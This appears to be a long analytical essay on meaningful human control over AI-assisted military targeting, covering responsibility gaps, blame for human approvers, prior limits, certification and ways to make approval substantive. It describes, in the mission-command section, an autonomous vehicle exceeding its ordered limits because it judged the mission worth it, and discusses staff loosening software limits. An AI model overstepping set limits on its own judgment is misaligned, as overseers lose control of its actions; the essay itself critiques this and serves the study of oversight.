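Posthumanists deny that the captain who approves targets was ever an independent controller whose role could be restored. Before the software was introduced, her maps, radio reports and training also shaped what she could notice and what she thought worth doing. According to the verification argument, by contrast, her control becomes nominal when she cannot check a nomination, and she could regain it if somebody gave her the means to do so.

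Suppose the captain gets her own drone and an hour to use it, and now rejects 80 per cent of wrong nominations and only 5 per cent of right ones. On the verification argument, her control over the target's identity is no longer nominal. A posthumanist can accept both figures and agree that fewer grain lorries will be hit, but would deny that the captain has become independent, because her judgement still relies on a camera somebody else chose and on training that taught her what a launcher looks like from above.

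The two arguments use "independent" differently. Verification requires evidence that could disagree with the software, not a person whom technology has never influenced. Even a posthuman captain can catch a mistake if her second source doesn't share the first one's errors. The posthumanist argument therefore does not refute the verification argument, and a force that accepted the posthumanist argument would still have good reason to buy the drone.

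Posthumanist accounts change what an inquiry should examine. An inspector who thinks only about verification might ask what evidence the captain had and whether she used it. After reading Amoore or Hälterlein and Weber, the inspector would also ask who set the threshold, what the software left off the screen and whether the captain's past approvals had trained it. These questions can have definite answers, and none of them requires settling what a human being is.

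### Responsibility, rifles and excuses

Posthumanist writers recognise that if the captain, the classifier and the queue produced the attack together, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it. Hayles (2022), in *Ethics for cognitive assemblages*, says that "alarmingly few" ethical frameworks suit such arrangements, because most consider only individual humans. Hälterlein and Weber think it seems inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for errors that the system's design encouraged, but they leave open how to assign responsibility instead.

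The most promising reply moves responsibility to the people who build and maintain the arrangement. Barad holds that we are accountable for the boundaries we help to draw. Suppose a colonel lowered the threshold, set a quota of nominations per hour and cut the captain's link to the analysts. He did not choose the lorry, but he made it unlikely that anyone would discover what it was carrying. We can blame the colonel without assuming that the captain was independent.

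A critic can ask why the colonel is any more independent than the captain, since his superiors, budget and software formed him as well. To answer, posthumanists have to accept that some people in an arrangement have more power to change it than others. Hälterlein and Weber allow for such differences by calling the relation between humans and machines reciprocal but asymmetrical. Fitzgerald makes the problem harder by extending responsibility to ordinary users of technology, including players whose video games may help to train machine vision. He says that "we are all, in some small part, responsible". That may be true, but it is little help to anyone investigating an attack, because a player who knows nothing of this and a colonel who sets a quota differ so much in knowledge and power.

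Fitzgerald wants collective action. His main precedent is a campaign that Black employees of Polaroid began in 1970 against the company's ties to apartheid South Africa. Polaroid left the country after years of pressure. He concedes that companies and armed forces can easily work around what recent tech campaigns have won. Protests by workers and the public led Google to give up its Project Maven contract, but Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft continued the project.

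Another objection is that the argument would also rule out control over much simpler weapons. A rifle changes what a soldier can do and how he sees a field, and a gunner with a map relies on surveyors he has never met. If dependence on technology rules out control, nobody using a weapon has ever controlled an attack, and the concept can no longer be used to distinguish a careful strike from a reckless one.

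Posthumanists can accept that tools have always shaped their users and still distinguish between tools. Hayles, in *The end of being human*, calls computational media the first technologies with cognitive abilities. Every few minutes, the captain's software does something like choosing what to show her, and an update may change how it does this, whereas the gunner's map does not select which farms to show him each morning. The difference is real but one of degree, and older weapons with sensors fall in between. This reply also weakens the original thesis. If degrees of influence matter, the captain can have more or less control, and the absence of a perfectly independent human no longer settles whether she has enough.

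States might also use the argument as an excuse to reject a treaty that requires human control. A defence ministry could argue at the UN talks that scholars have shown such control to be a myth. Fitzgerald describes a similar defence in a 2015 television debate on drone strikes. Christine Fair, a security scholar who supported the strikes, said that the tools in use could not identify the people killed. Fitzgerald objects that she did not see this ignorance as a reason to stop the strikes.

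An attacker that can't find out whom it is killing should hold its fire, but this follows from the duty to verify targets, not from posthumanism. The description of control as spread through an assemblage could, by itself, be used to argue for a ban, for better interfaces or for doing nothing. Hälterlein and Weber call the military language of "responsible AI" an evasive manoeuvre, and a government could use the word "assemblage" in the same way.

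### Heller's attack on the idealised human

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller also thinks that critics of autonomous weapons idealise people, but he draws the opposite lesson. He makes his case in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2023). Schwarz and Renic quote the article at length in their reply, *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), published in the same journal's online edition.

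Heller argues that critics credit soldiers with moral qualities that real soldiers often lack in combat. He lists biases that make it hard for people to obey the law of war, such as overconfidence, stereotyping and confirmation bias, and doubts that training can remove them. In his view, parts of the principle of distinction, such as recognising combatants or surrender, involve "little more than object recognition". He concludes that "humans are the problem, not the solution" in complying with the law, and that war without human control promises less needless death.

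He also denies that machines take over a moral decision, because people still determine what kinds of target the weapon attacks. He compares using the weapon to using CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a torpedo, and to reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot at an area without knowing who is there. He objects that a moral rule against such weapons would forbid them even if they killed fewer civilians.

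Schwarz and Renic reply that critics do not need to think soldiers are good. They argue that the law of war was made by and for fallible people, and that only people can understand what it means to kill someone. They accept that the older weapons raise similar problems but say that newer systems identify targets from much broader criteria. Their strongest point is that Heller compares real soldiers with an almost perfect machine, and that some of his figures come from companies' own publicity. One figure, nearly 95 per cent certainty in detecting weapons, comes from a promotional video for a product designed for places like shopping malls and hotels.

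They illustrate current practice with a Bloomberg report on Project Maven, in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. The example is a warning about how armed forces use these systems, but it does not show that soldiers would do better without them. They base their doubts about machine vision on papers from 2020 and 2024, so these doubts may soon be out of date. They acknowledge that some of the technology's problems may shrink, and they treat the matter as an open question.

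Heller agrees with the posthumanists that no clear-headed, self-contained human was ever in charge of the violence. He infers that armed forces might do better to remove the human from the decision. To a posthumanist, this repeats the mistake he criticises, because it treats bias as belonging to the soldier and the machine as free of it. People labelled the machine's training images and set its threshold, so their stereotypes may still affect its output after the soldier is removed. Schwarz and Renic also depart from posthumanism here, because they insist on the difference between human and technological agency.

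Part of the dispute can be tested. A fair test would compare a whole headquarters that used the weapon with one that did not, in the same conditions, and count the civilians each would have harmed. Comparing only a soldier's accuracy with a classifier's would leave out the people and procedures around both. If the headquarters with the weapon harmed fewer civilians, Heller would have the evidence he now lacks. Critics who hold that a machine must never select a person to kill would still object, because their case does not depend on the number of deaths.

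## Who answers for an attack when approval is nominal

Both headquarters in that comparison would harm some civilians, whose families would want to know who was responsible. A government with a human in the loop can point to the officer who approved the attack. If her approval was nominal, blaming her may be unfair and may hide what went wrong.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines which learn will create such gaps:

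1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict.
3. When such behaviour causes harm, neither of them had the necessary knowledge and control.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the user and the maker. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody instructed the lift to do that, and its maker could not have foreseen it.

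The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could make such choices, the commander could not predict this attack, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias does not conclude this, because he thinks society will not give up learning machines.

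The captain's software may not learn after delivery, but it is so opaque that its developers still can't predict which lorries it will mislabel. They can measure how often it mislabels them, so Matthias's second premise applies to individual mistakes but not to the overall error rate.

Matthias considers adding a human check only in a footnote, about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and accept responsibility for it, but he says that if every machine had an expert, nobody would need the machine. Armed forces have adopted an arrangement he did not discuss, in which a person approves every output without being able to verify it. She is responsible on paper, but by his first premise she is no more responsible for the mislabelled lorry than the lift's operator is for the missed meeting, because she did not know the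 relevant fact and had no way to find it out.

Nominal responsibility can still reassure people. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, quotes IBM's claim that a human in the loop helps to ensure "that an actual person is accountable". He objects that "human in the loop" sets no threshold for how much the person must contribute. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole* (2026) calls the result "accountability by default", in which the operator is legally responsible for outcomes she could not realistically predict or prevent. This fairly describes where blame may fall, but it overstates what a criminal court could do to her.

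### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, although the operator had little control over it. The metaphor comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system's reputation by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator.

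One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft's computers stopped preventing manoeuvres that could cause a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose to recover, but it was soon so high that the computer treated its readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The two pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

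The French investigators listed several causes, including poor training and the design of the warnings. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, who, in the investigators' words, had lost "cognitive control". Elish thinks the certification rules encouraged this focus on the pilots. Under these rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover counts as the pilot's failure.

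In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). It faulted Airbus for underestimating the problem with the sensors and Air France for failing to train its crews. The presiding judge said that nothing could be held against the pilots. A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023, and both said they would appeal the conviction. The verdict doesn't refute Elish, who was writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. It does show that an inquiry can move the blame back to the organisations, although this one took 17 years.

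The nearest human may also be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez. LAist reported that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors say she was streaming a television show on her phone, according to FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. If so, she could have done something about the danger and didn't, which is not true of the captain.

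A closer military parallel is the reprimand recommended for the Patriot's tactical director in 2003, who had worked as the Army trained him to.

### One wrong strike and six candidates

Suppose the captain's lorry was carrying grain, and the missile killed the driver and two people in the farmhouse. An investigator now considers everyone who contributed to the attack.

A war crime is the hardest charge to prove. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor generally has to show that the accused intentionally directed an attack at civilians or civilian objects, or launched one knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, meaning roughly that the accused knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. It did not accept negligence, which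 is failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed.

The captain who approved the attack believed that she was attacking a launcher. An honest mistake like this rules out intent, so the ignorance that made her approval nominal also protects her from conviction. A prosecutor could at least argue recklessness if she had approved all 108 flags after reading a local test showing that only one in twelve was correct, because she would have known that each attack was far more likely to hit an ordinary lorry. Her own army could discipline her for less than recklessness. In US military law, for example, negligence can be enough for dereliction of duty, though someone would have to show that she had a duty to check the flags and some means of doing so.

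This gives armed forces a bad incentive, because an approver who never sees the error rate is harder to convict than one who does.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, but the rule requires a crime by a subordinate. If the captain committed none, the colonel who brought in the software had no crime to prevent. The software's mistake doesn't count as a crime because software is not a person. A prosecutor could instead charge the colonel with a crime of his own if he had seen the local test and ordered his officers to approve the flags anyway. If he never asked for a test, he was probably negligent, which is generally not enough for a war crime.

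The lawyer advised that a launcher beside a farmhouse could be a lawful target, and that advice may have been correct. To convict him as an accomplice, a prosecutor would have to show at least that he knew his advice would assist a crime, and the Rome Statute appears to require that he gave it for that purpose. He can reply that someone else was responsible for identifying the vehicle as a launcher.

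**The developer.** The same tests for accomplices apply, and the developer may have finished work years before the war. A company that knew its system performed poorly in farmland and concealed this would be easier to blame. The families could try a civil claim, but US law gives military contractors a defence if they followed precise, government-approved specifications and warned the government of dangers they knew about. The system's opacity is only a partial excuse, because the developer's engineers could have measured its error rate, although they could not have predicted this label.

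The procurement official bought the software after a trial on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, and never asked how it would perform where launchers were rare. That decision may have contributed more to the deaths than the captain's did. But buying software carelessly is not an international crime, and the official's employer may be the only body that can impose a penalty.

**The state.** A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it because they are part of the state. The claimant generally doesn't have to prove that any individual was guilty, and can combine the conduct of all the officials involved. At Minab, for example, the analyst who recorded the school, the staff who left the main database unchanged and the people who approved the strike all acted for the United States.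 Under Article 57, the claimant would have to show that checking the lorry was feasible, perhaps because a drone was free that morning. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the law when the state did everything feasible.

Shared work is more often the obstacle to holding individuals responsible than opacity is. The colonel could have ordered a local test and the official could have demanded one, so there was fault, but it was spread among people who had not meant to hit a grain lorry. Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands". It differs from the gap that Matthias described, in which everyone acted properly.

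### Whether the gap can be closed

One way to close this gap is to hold people responsible for deploying the system. Suppose the colonel uses software whose flags are right 98 times in 100, and his officers approve 1,000 of them with no other evidence. He should expect about 20 wrong attacks. He can't know which ones, but he chose a policy with that result. An inquiry can ask whether he tested the software properly, told his officers its error rate and used the drones he had. The tracing condition for meaningful human control has a similar aim, since it requires somebody who understands the system and can be held responsible for its effects.

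Sparrow's supporters can answer that this covers only the risk. If the colonel did everything well, the 20 attacks still happen and nobody is to blame for them. Matthias accepts that some harms are nobody's fault. When a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. But that society chose to send the vehicle, whereas the grain driver's family had no say in the colonel's policy and will bear the loss unless someone compensates them.

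A state can be held responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty. Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates it to pay compensation "if the case demands". This is difficult to enforce because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, and immunity rules usually prevent families from suing a foreign state in their own courts. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, but did not admit legal liability.

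Payment may also leave people feeling that nobody has answered for the deaths. The Paris court fined Air France and Airbus the maximum, 225,000 euros each. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Flight 447, told AP that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time (*Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*, 2026). A state that pays compensation out of taxes leaves the same complaint and, unlike the two companies, has not been convicted of anything.

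A more sceptical reply is that most mistakes in ordinary war already go unpunished. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that the attack was unintentional. No AI was involved in that decision, so replacing the captain's software with human analysts would not guarantee that anyone went to prison for the attack on the grain lorry.

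This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI created the problem. It is less helpful to a government that defends its software by pointing to the accountable human, because it implies that the human was unlikely to be held seriously accountable. The Kunduz investigators could at least reconstruct why people had misidentified the hospital and discipline them for it. If the captain's headquarters kept no record of what was on her screen, an inquiry into the lorry might not get that far.

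### The freedom not to attack

There may be a reason to want a human involved other than blame or accuracy. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers. They still object to these weapons because the law permits but never requires attacks on legitimate targets, and an autonomous weapon would use all the force the law allows, while a soldier can always hold fire.

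Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't feel like it, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whether the motive is compassion or a whim. It preserves the humanity of the soldier who makes it and allows the person being targeted to hope. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh the argument, and that a weapon programmed to show restraint would weaken part of it.

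This freedom is different from a right to disobey orders. If a general orders the captain to destroy the lorry, the law of war still doesn't require her to destroy it, but her own army may punish her for refusing. Her Reject button gives her the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky describe only if her superiors have really left the decision to her.

Shany and Shereshevsky think that if people have free choice at all, advisory software leaves it intact, because an officer who defers to a machine has chosen to defer and could still override it. They add that courts hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under severe pressure, which suggests that a pressured choice still counts as a choice. That seems right, but guilt requires more than freedom. The captain was free to press Reject but didn't know that the lorry was carrying grain.

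So on their account a nominal approver keeps the power that matters. But Orwell held his fire partly because he could see the man holding up his trousers as he ran. The captain sees only a lorry, a label and a score, none of which could move her to spare the driver. She could still reject the nomination on a whim, but engineers could program an autonomous weapon to spare one target in five at random, and its targets would have the same grounds for hope. If her whim is worth more than a random number, it is presumably because she could respond to a person in front of her, but she cannot see the driver on her screen.

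Checking a target's label would not necessarily make an operator consider the people she would be attacking. Radio intercepts might prove that a lorry was a launcher without showing her anything about its crew. Live video might show her the crew asleep in the shade, and she could decide to spare them even if she had no idea whether the label was right.

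## Control exercised before the attack: testing, limits and command

A commander who launches a radar-hunting drone such as the Harpy will never see the people operating the radar, so he can't decide to spare them. Several writers still think he may have more control over his attack than the captain has over hers, because he chose the kind of target, the area and the time, perhaps knowing that only enemy radars were operating there. On this view, people exercise the decisive control when they design a weapon, test it, limit its mission and order its use.

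A defender of this view can accept all the critics' claims about the captain. If earlier limits have excluded nearly all the wrong targets, few wrong attacks will go ahead even if she approves every nomination. Weak approval would then not be evidence that control was missing.

### Extending a will or handing it over

The philosopher Nathan Wood defends weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in or on the loop. Wood (2026) compares them to an office thermostat. If he sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, he controls the temperature even though the thermostat adjusts the heating all day without further input from him. If he forgets to change the setting when a colleague who falls ill in the cold visits, he has failed his colleague but is still in control of the thermostat.

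Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop. There they have several ways to narrow what the weapon can do:

- **Hardware.** A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tower block.
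- **Place and time.** Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machines. A commander could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be.
- **Target settings.** The commander can require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings that it must not attack.

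Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if its user understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. With a "will-offloading" system, people hand over decisions they should make themselves. His typical example is decision-support software, which gives its recommendation first and so influences everything the user then thinks about. Users who trust the software more than themselves begin to defer to it, and at that point, he says, they are "meat-robots pressing buttons". He accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

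A government therefore can't use Wood's argument to defend the captain's Approve button. He would probably say that she has less control than someone who launches a carefully limited autonomous weapon, even though only she is in the loop.

Wood's distinction is less sharp than he suggests. He rejects the objection that setting the parameters of nomination software is the same as setting those of a weapon, on the grounds that the weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, while the software's user acts after the recommendation. But a commander can launch a weapon without thinking anything through, or restrict nomination software beforehand to a desert valley where only launchers drive. The important question in both cases is how many wrong targets remain within the limits.

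He also says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it criminally. The person may control the gun, but that control does not protect anyone the bullets hit. Prior limits can replace a check on each target only if they control what the weapon hits as well as when someone launches it.

### Certification before the attack

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes "meaningful human certification" in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She thinks the moment of attack is a bad time to rely on human judgment because people are under stress, with little time and incomplete information.

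One of her examples comes from northern Iraq in 1994, when US F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a US radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but a colleague on the same aircraft, who was talking to the fighters, didn't know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

Cummings proposes that a senior decision-maker certify in advance that the target is legitimate and state under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would also certify in advance that the weapon could identify the target and respond to changes better than people could in similar circumstances. They would have to prove this in rigorous tests, and US manufacturers would lose their current legal protection over battlefield accidents.

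In 2019 she thought the Tomahawk missile met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. She thought no weapon relying on machine learning met it for moving targets, partly because vision software that recognised a school bus could fail when the bus was on its side. That assessment of the technology may be out of date. She also acknowledged the harder problem that engineers did not know how to test such systems for mistakes in unforeseen conditions.

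Cummings's other example shows how certification can fail even when the weapon works. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers missed the error. Cummings replies that accountability is at least clear in such cases. But somebody still had to verify the target, and certification only moved that task earlier. At Minab, the missiles that hit the school were Tomahawks, the weapon she considered reliable enough.

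### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace the word "control" with "command". Many Western armies use mission command, in which a commander states a mission's purpose, desired result and acceptable risks, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would treat an autonomous machine as one of these subordinates. They argue that constant human control wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it fails when an enemy jams the radio link. Accountability would rest on the whole unit, with its training, rules and chain of command.

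Hepworth and colleagues use a rescue as an example of mission command working as it should. A commander orders an uncrewed vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, and to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, the way round it adds 7 per cent, and the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander's main aim was to save the soldier. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives.

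That is reasonable for a rescue, but fixed limits such as fuel or an automatic shutdown are better suited to weapons. A weapon might be ordered to destroy launchers in a valley and to ask before attacking anything outside it. If a vehicle crosses the ridge and the radio link fails, a weapon that follows the broader aim of destroying launchers will attack. If the vehicle was carrying grain, withholding approval later cannot correct the mistake. A machine allowed to exceed its limits for the sake of the mission has to judge when to do so, which is what the limits were meant to avoid.

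### Whether AI makes human judgment more important

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay distinguish two parts of a decision: prediction, which means filling in missing information, and judgment, which means deciding what matters. Working out whether the lorry is a launcher is prediction, while deciding whether destroying it is worth the danger to the family in the farmhouse is judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, because decisions need both.

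They add that one human decision can cover many cases if a commander can specify the judgment precisely in advance. This works best when data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics. When goals are clear but data are poor, they expect targeting errors. When the judgment is difficult, people have to make it for each case.

King (2025) interviewed more than 120 people in armed forces, government and industry for *AI, Automation, and War*. He concludes that AI helps commanders to plan and find targets but will not replace them. According to the University of Exeter, civilian technicians have moved into operational headquarters to make the AI work. King says that even when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Alnajar, reviewing the book, objects that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight.

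Even if judgment has become more valuable, armed forces may not have enough of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that war may not provide the good data and clear judgment that AI needs. More judgment would also not correct the captain's false label, because that is a mistake in prediction.

### A warship and a city

Two invented cases show where limits set in advance can replace a human approver. In the first, a weapon may attack only one class of enemy warship, in one area of open sea, for one hour, after which it shuts down. A patrol aircraft has found no other vessel in the area or within 20 nautical miles of its edge, so no ship slower than 20 knots can enter within the hour.

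The weapon then has little to confuse with its target. A class of warship also has a known size and shape, so engineers can test the software on ships whose identity they know. The weapon could still attack a fast ferry or a crew trying to surrender. But a person approving the attack from the weapon's own sensor image would add little protection against misidentification.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic also uses ships as an example with a low risk to civilians. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), she sees no significant moral difference between picking a single target and defining the targets inside a box drawn on a map, as long as the information is equally good. With warships, the information may be equally good.

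In the second case, software nominates individuals in a city of a million people from their phone contacts and movements. Suppose that 2,000 of them are fighters, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It then flags 1,800 fighters and 9,980 other people, so about 15 per cent of the flags are correct. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the software could flag only about one in 5,000 of the non-fighters.

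The limits that worked at sea do much less here:

- **Time.** Shutting the software down after an hour doesn't help, because the civilians are there all day.
- **Area.** A smaller district still contains both fighters and civilians. Excluding the hospital protects a nurse only while she is at work.
- **Target description.** A phone may be in somebody else's pocket, and a fighter's relatives or doctor may have similar contacts. Raising the threshold could remove some of these people, but nobody can tell how many without a sample of people whose status is known.

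A civilian's legal protection can depend on what they are doing at the time of the attack, which nobody can determine when choosing a setting a week earlier. Someone therefore has to check each person shortly before any attack. If the approver can't do this, the earlier limits don't make up for the missing check.

The captain's lorry falls between these cases. If her commander could confirm that the district was closed to farm traffic, the software would have fewer lorries to mislabel and her weak review would matter less. While farmers are using the roads, she needs a way to check each vehicle.

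### How prior control can fail

Even the warship case depends on tests that resemble real use. In *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Shoker and Dorsey argued that armed forces lack such tests for the language models they now use in targeting. Companies mostly test models in controlled, static settings. Their standard safety tests don't cover the law of war or military decision support. According to Shoker and Dorsey, a state needs to test the model together with its data, screen and operators, the chain of command, and the speed at which they all work.

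A test can measure the wrong thing. The Pentagon reported that new software tools had cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this figure, and it measures speed, not how many civilians the staff correctly located. The same report recorded that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians had shrunk from about 40 staff to nine during 2025. A former naval intelligence officer, writing for Georgia Tech (2026) about AI in the war with Iran, warned that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. Results from a well-staffed exercise might therefore not apply to a headquarters with fewer staff.

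Conditions can also change after a good test. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an intelligent enemy to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it. For example, a warship might sail close to a passenger ferry, or fighters might leave their phones with relatives. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* accepts that testing cannot predict every outcome, and says commanders need to know how a system is likely to fail. But it maintains that the limits commanders set can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Short missions make this more likely, because they give the enemy less time to adapt.

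Commanders can also loosen limits under pressure. Suppose the hour passes with no sign of the warship, and the commander extends the mission to three hours. A ship travelling at 20 knots could now arrive from 60 nautical miles away, but the patrol aircraft searched only the first 20 miles around the area. The commander can therefore no longer rely on that search to rule out other ships entering the area during the mission.

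In their War Room article, Hill and Gerras describe how staff might loosen limits without permission, by letting the software handle more decisions by itself or by reducing the information it displays so that they can decide faster. This is a prediction, not a measured result. Wood's argument does not cover such changes, because he assumes that users act in good faith and take sensible precautions. An armed force could make the changes harder by requiring a second officer to authorise them and by recording them.

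### Approval at machine speed

Hill and Gerras also argue that relying on a human approver is unworkable in fast, high-intensity war. They compare the approver to Lucy in the sitcom *I Love Lucy*, who has to wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. She and her friend fall behind and hide chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

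The captain could fall behind in the same way. If twelve nominations arrive each hour and she spends ten minutes on each, she reviews six. After an eight-hour shift, 48 are waiting, and she would need another eight hours to clear them. By then many of the vehicles will have moved. To keep up, she must review each nomination less carefully, get help, or receive fewer nominations.

Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that can kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a machine built to account for risks to people might make more compassionate choices than a person using AI built only for decision support.

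Their argument is convincing for defence against incoming missiles, where nobody has time to deliberate. It is weaker for choosing targets in a city. They cite an Israeli officer's statement that, with Lavender, another 36,000 targets were always waiting. If that is accurate, the software created the queue, and no incoming attack made it urgent to clear. A headquarters in that position could work more slowly, nominate fewer people and review each one properly, which a crew under missile attack cannot do.

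### Measures that could make approval substantive

Where limits can't exclude most wrong targets, an armed force could require an independent source for each nomination. In the city, this might be live video showing who was carrying the phone. The video could reveal mistakes that don't appear in the software's own data, but it would be expensive. Half an hour of drone video for each of 1,000 targets a day comes to 500 hours, or about 21 drones in the air around the clock. The drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues provides reasonable evidence for this measure, because even a faint memory helped participants catch wrong advice. Given the Vincennes case, the force should also assign somebody to look at the second source.

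A minimum review time would lock the Approve button for a set period, such as ten minutes. The lock wouldn't detect mistakes by itself, though a log could record which officers opened no files and pressed Approve as soon as it ended. With a ten-minute lock, each reviewer could handle at most six nominations an hour, so the force would need more reviewers or fewer nominations. It would also have to exempt urgent defence. More time would probably have saved the Tornado but might have changed nothing at Minab.

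Planting false nominations among known real targets, as in the exercise described earlier, would directly measure how well an officer tells the two apart. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. The force would need a fairly large number of planted cases. If an officer catches 16 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71 to 87 per cent, but at ten minutes each, those 100 cases take almost 17 hours. In a live system, a planted target that slipped past the safeguards could also lead to a real attack. The experiments on automation bias show that the method can measure performance, but not that it would keep officers alert over months of real operations.

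Tracking rejection rates is easier, since the software can record every decision. Investigators could use the records to find an officer who has approved 1,000 nominations in a row, or a unit whose rejections stopped when a new commander arrived. But a high rate doesn't prove careful review, as the earlier calculation showed, and a low rate has more than one possible cause. Davidovic describes how designers might find that operators distrust correct advice whenever something that looks like a school bus is near the target. If the designers remove the misleading object from the display, the operators accept the advice and rejections fall. Rejection rates are therefore useful mainly as a warning, and investigators would need a record of changes to the display to interpret them.

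Under protection for refusal, no officer would suffer for rejecting a nomination with a stated reason, even if the target turned out to be real. Officers could then voice doubts they now keep to themselves, especially if someone outside the chain of command read their reasons. But some real launchers would escape, and a few officers might reject difficult cases to avoid responsibility. The evidence for protecting refusal is indirect. Training discouraged the Patriot crew from holding fire on the Tornado, which suggests that permission to refuse is not enough. The West Point cadets risked no punishment for overruling the AI, so their results don't show what officers do when a superior wants targets approved. An armed force could test this in an exercise by telling half the reviewers that they would have to justify every rejection to their commander, and the other half that they would not.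 It could then compare how many planted false nominations each group approved.

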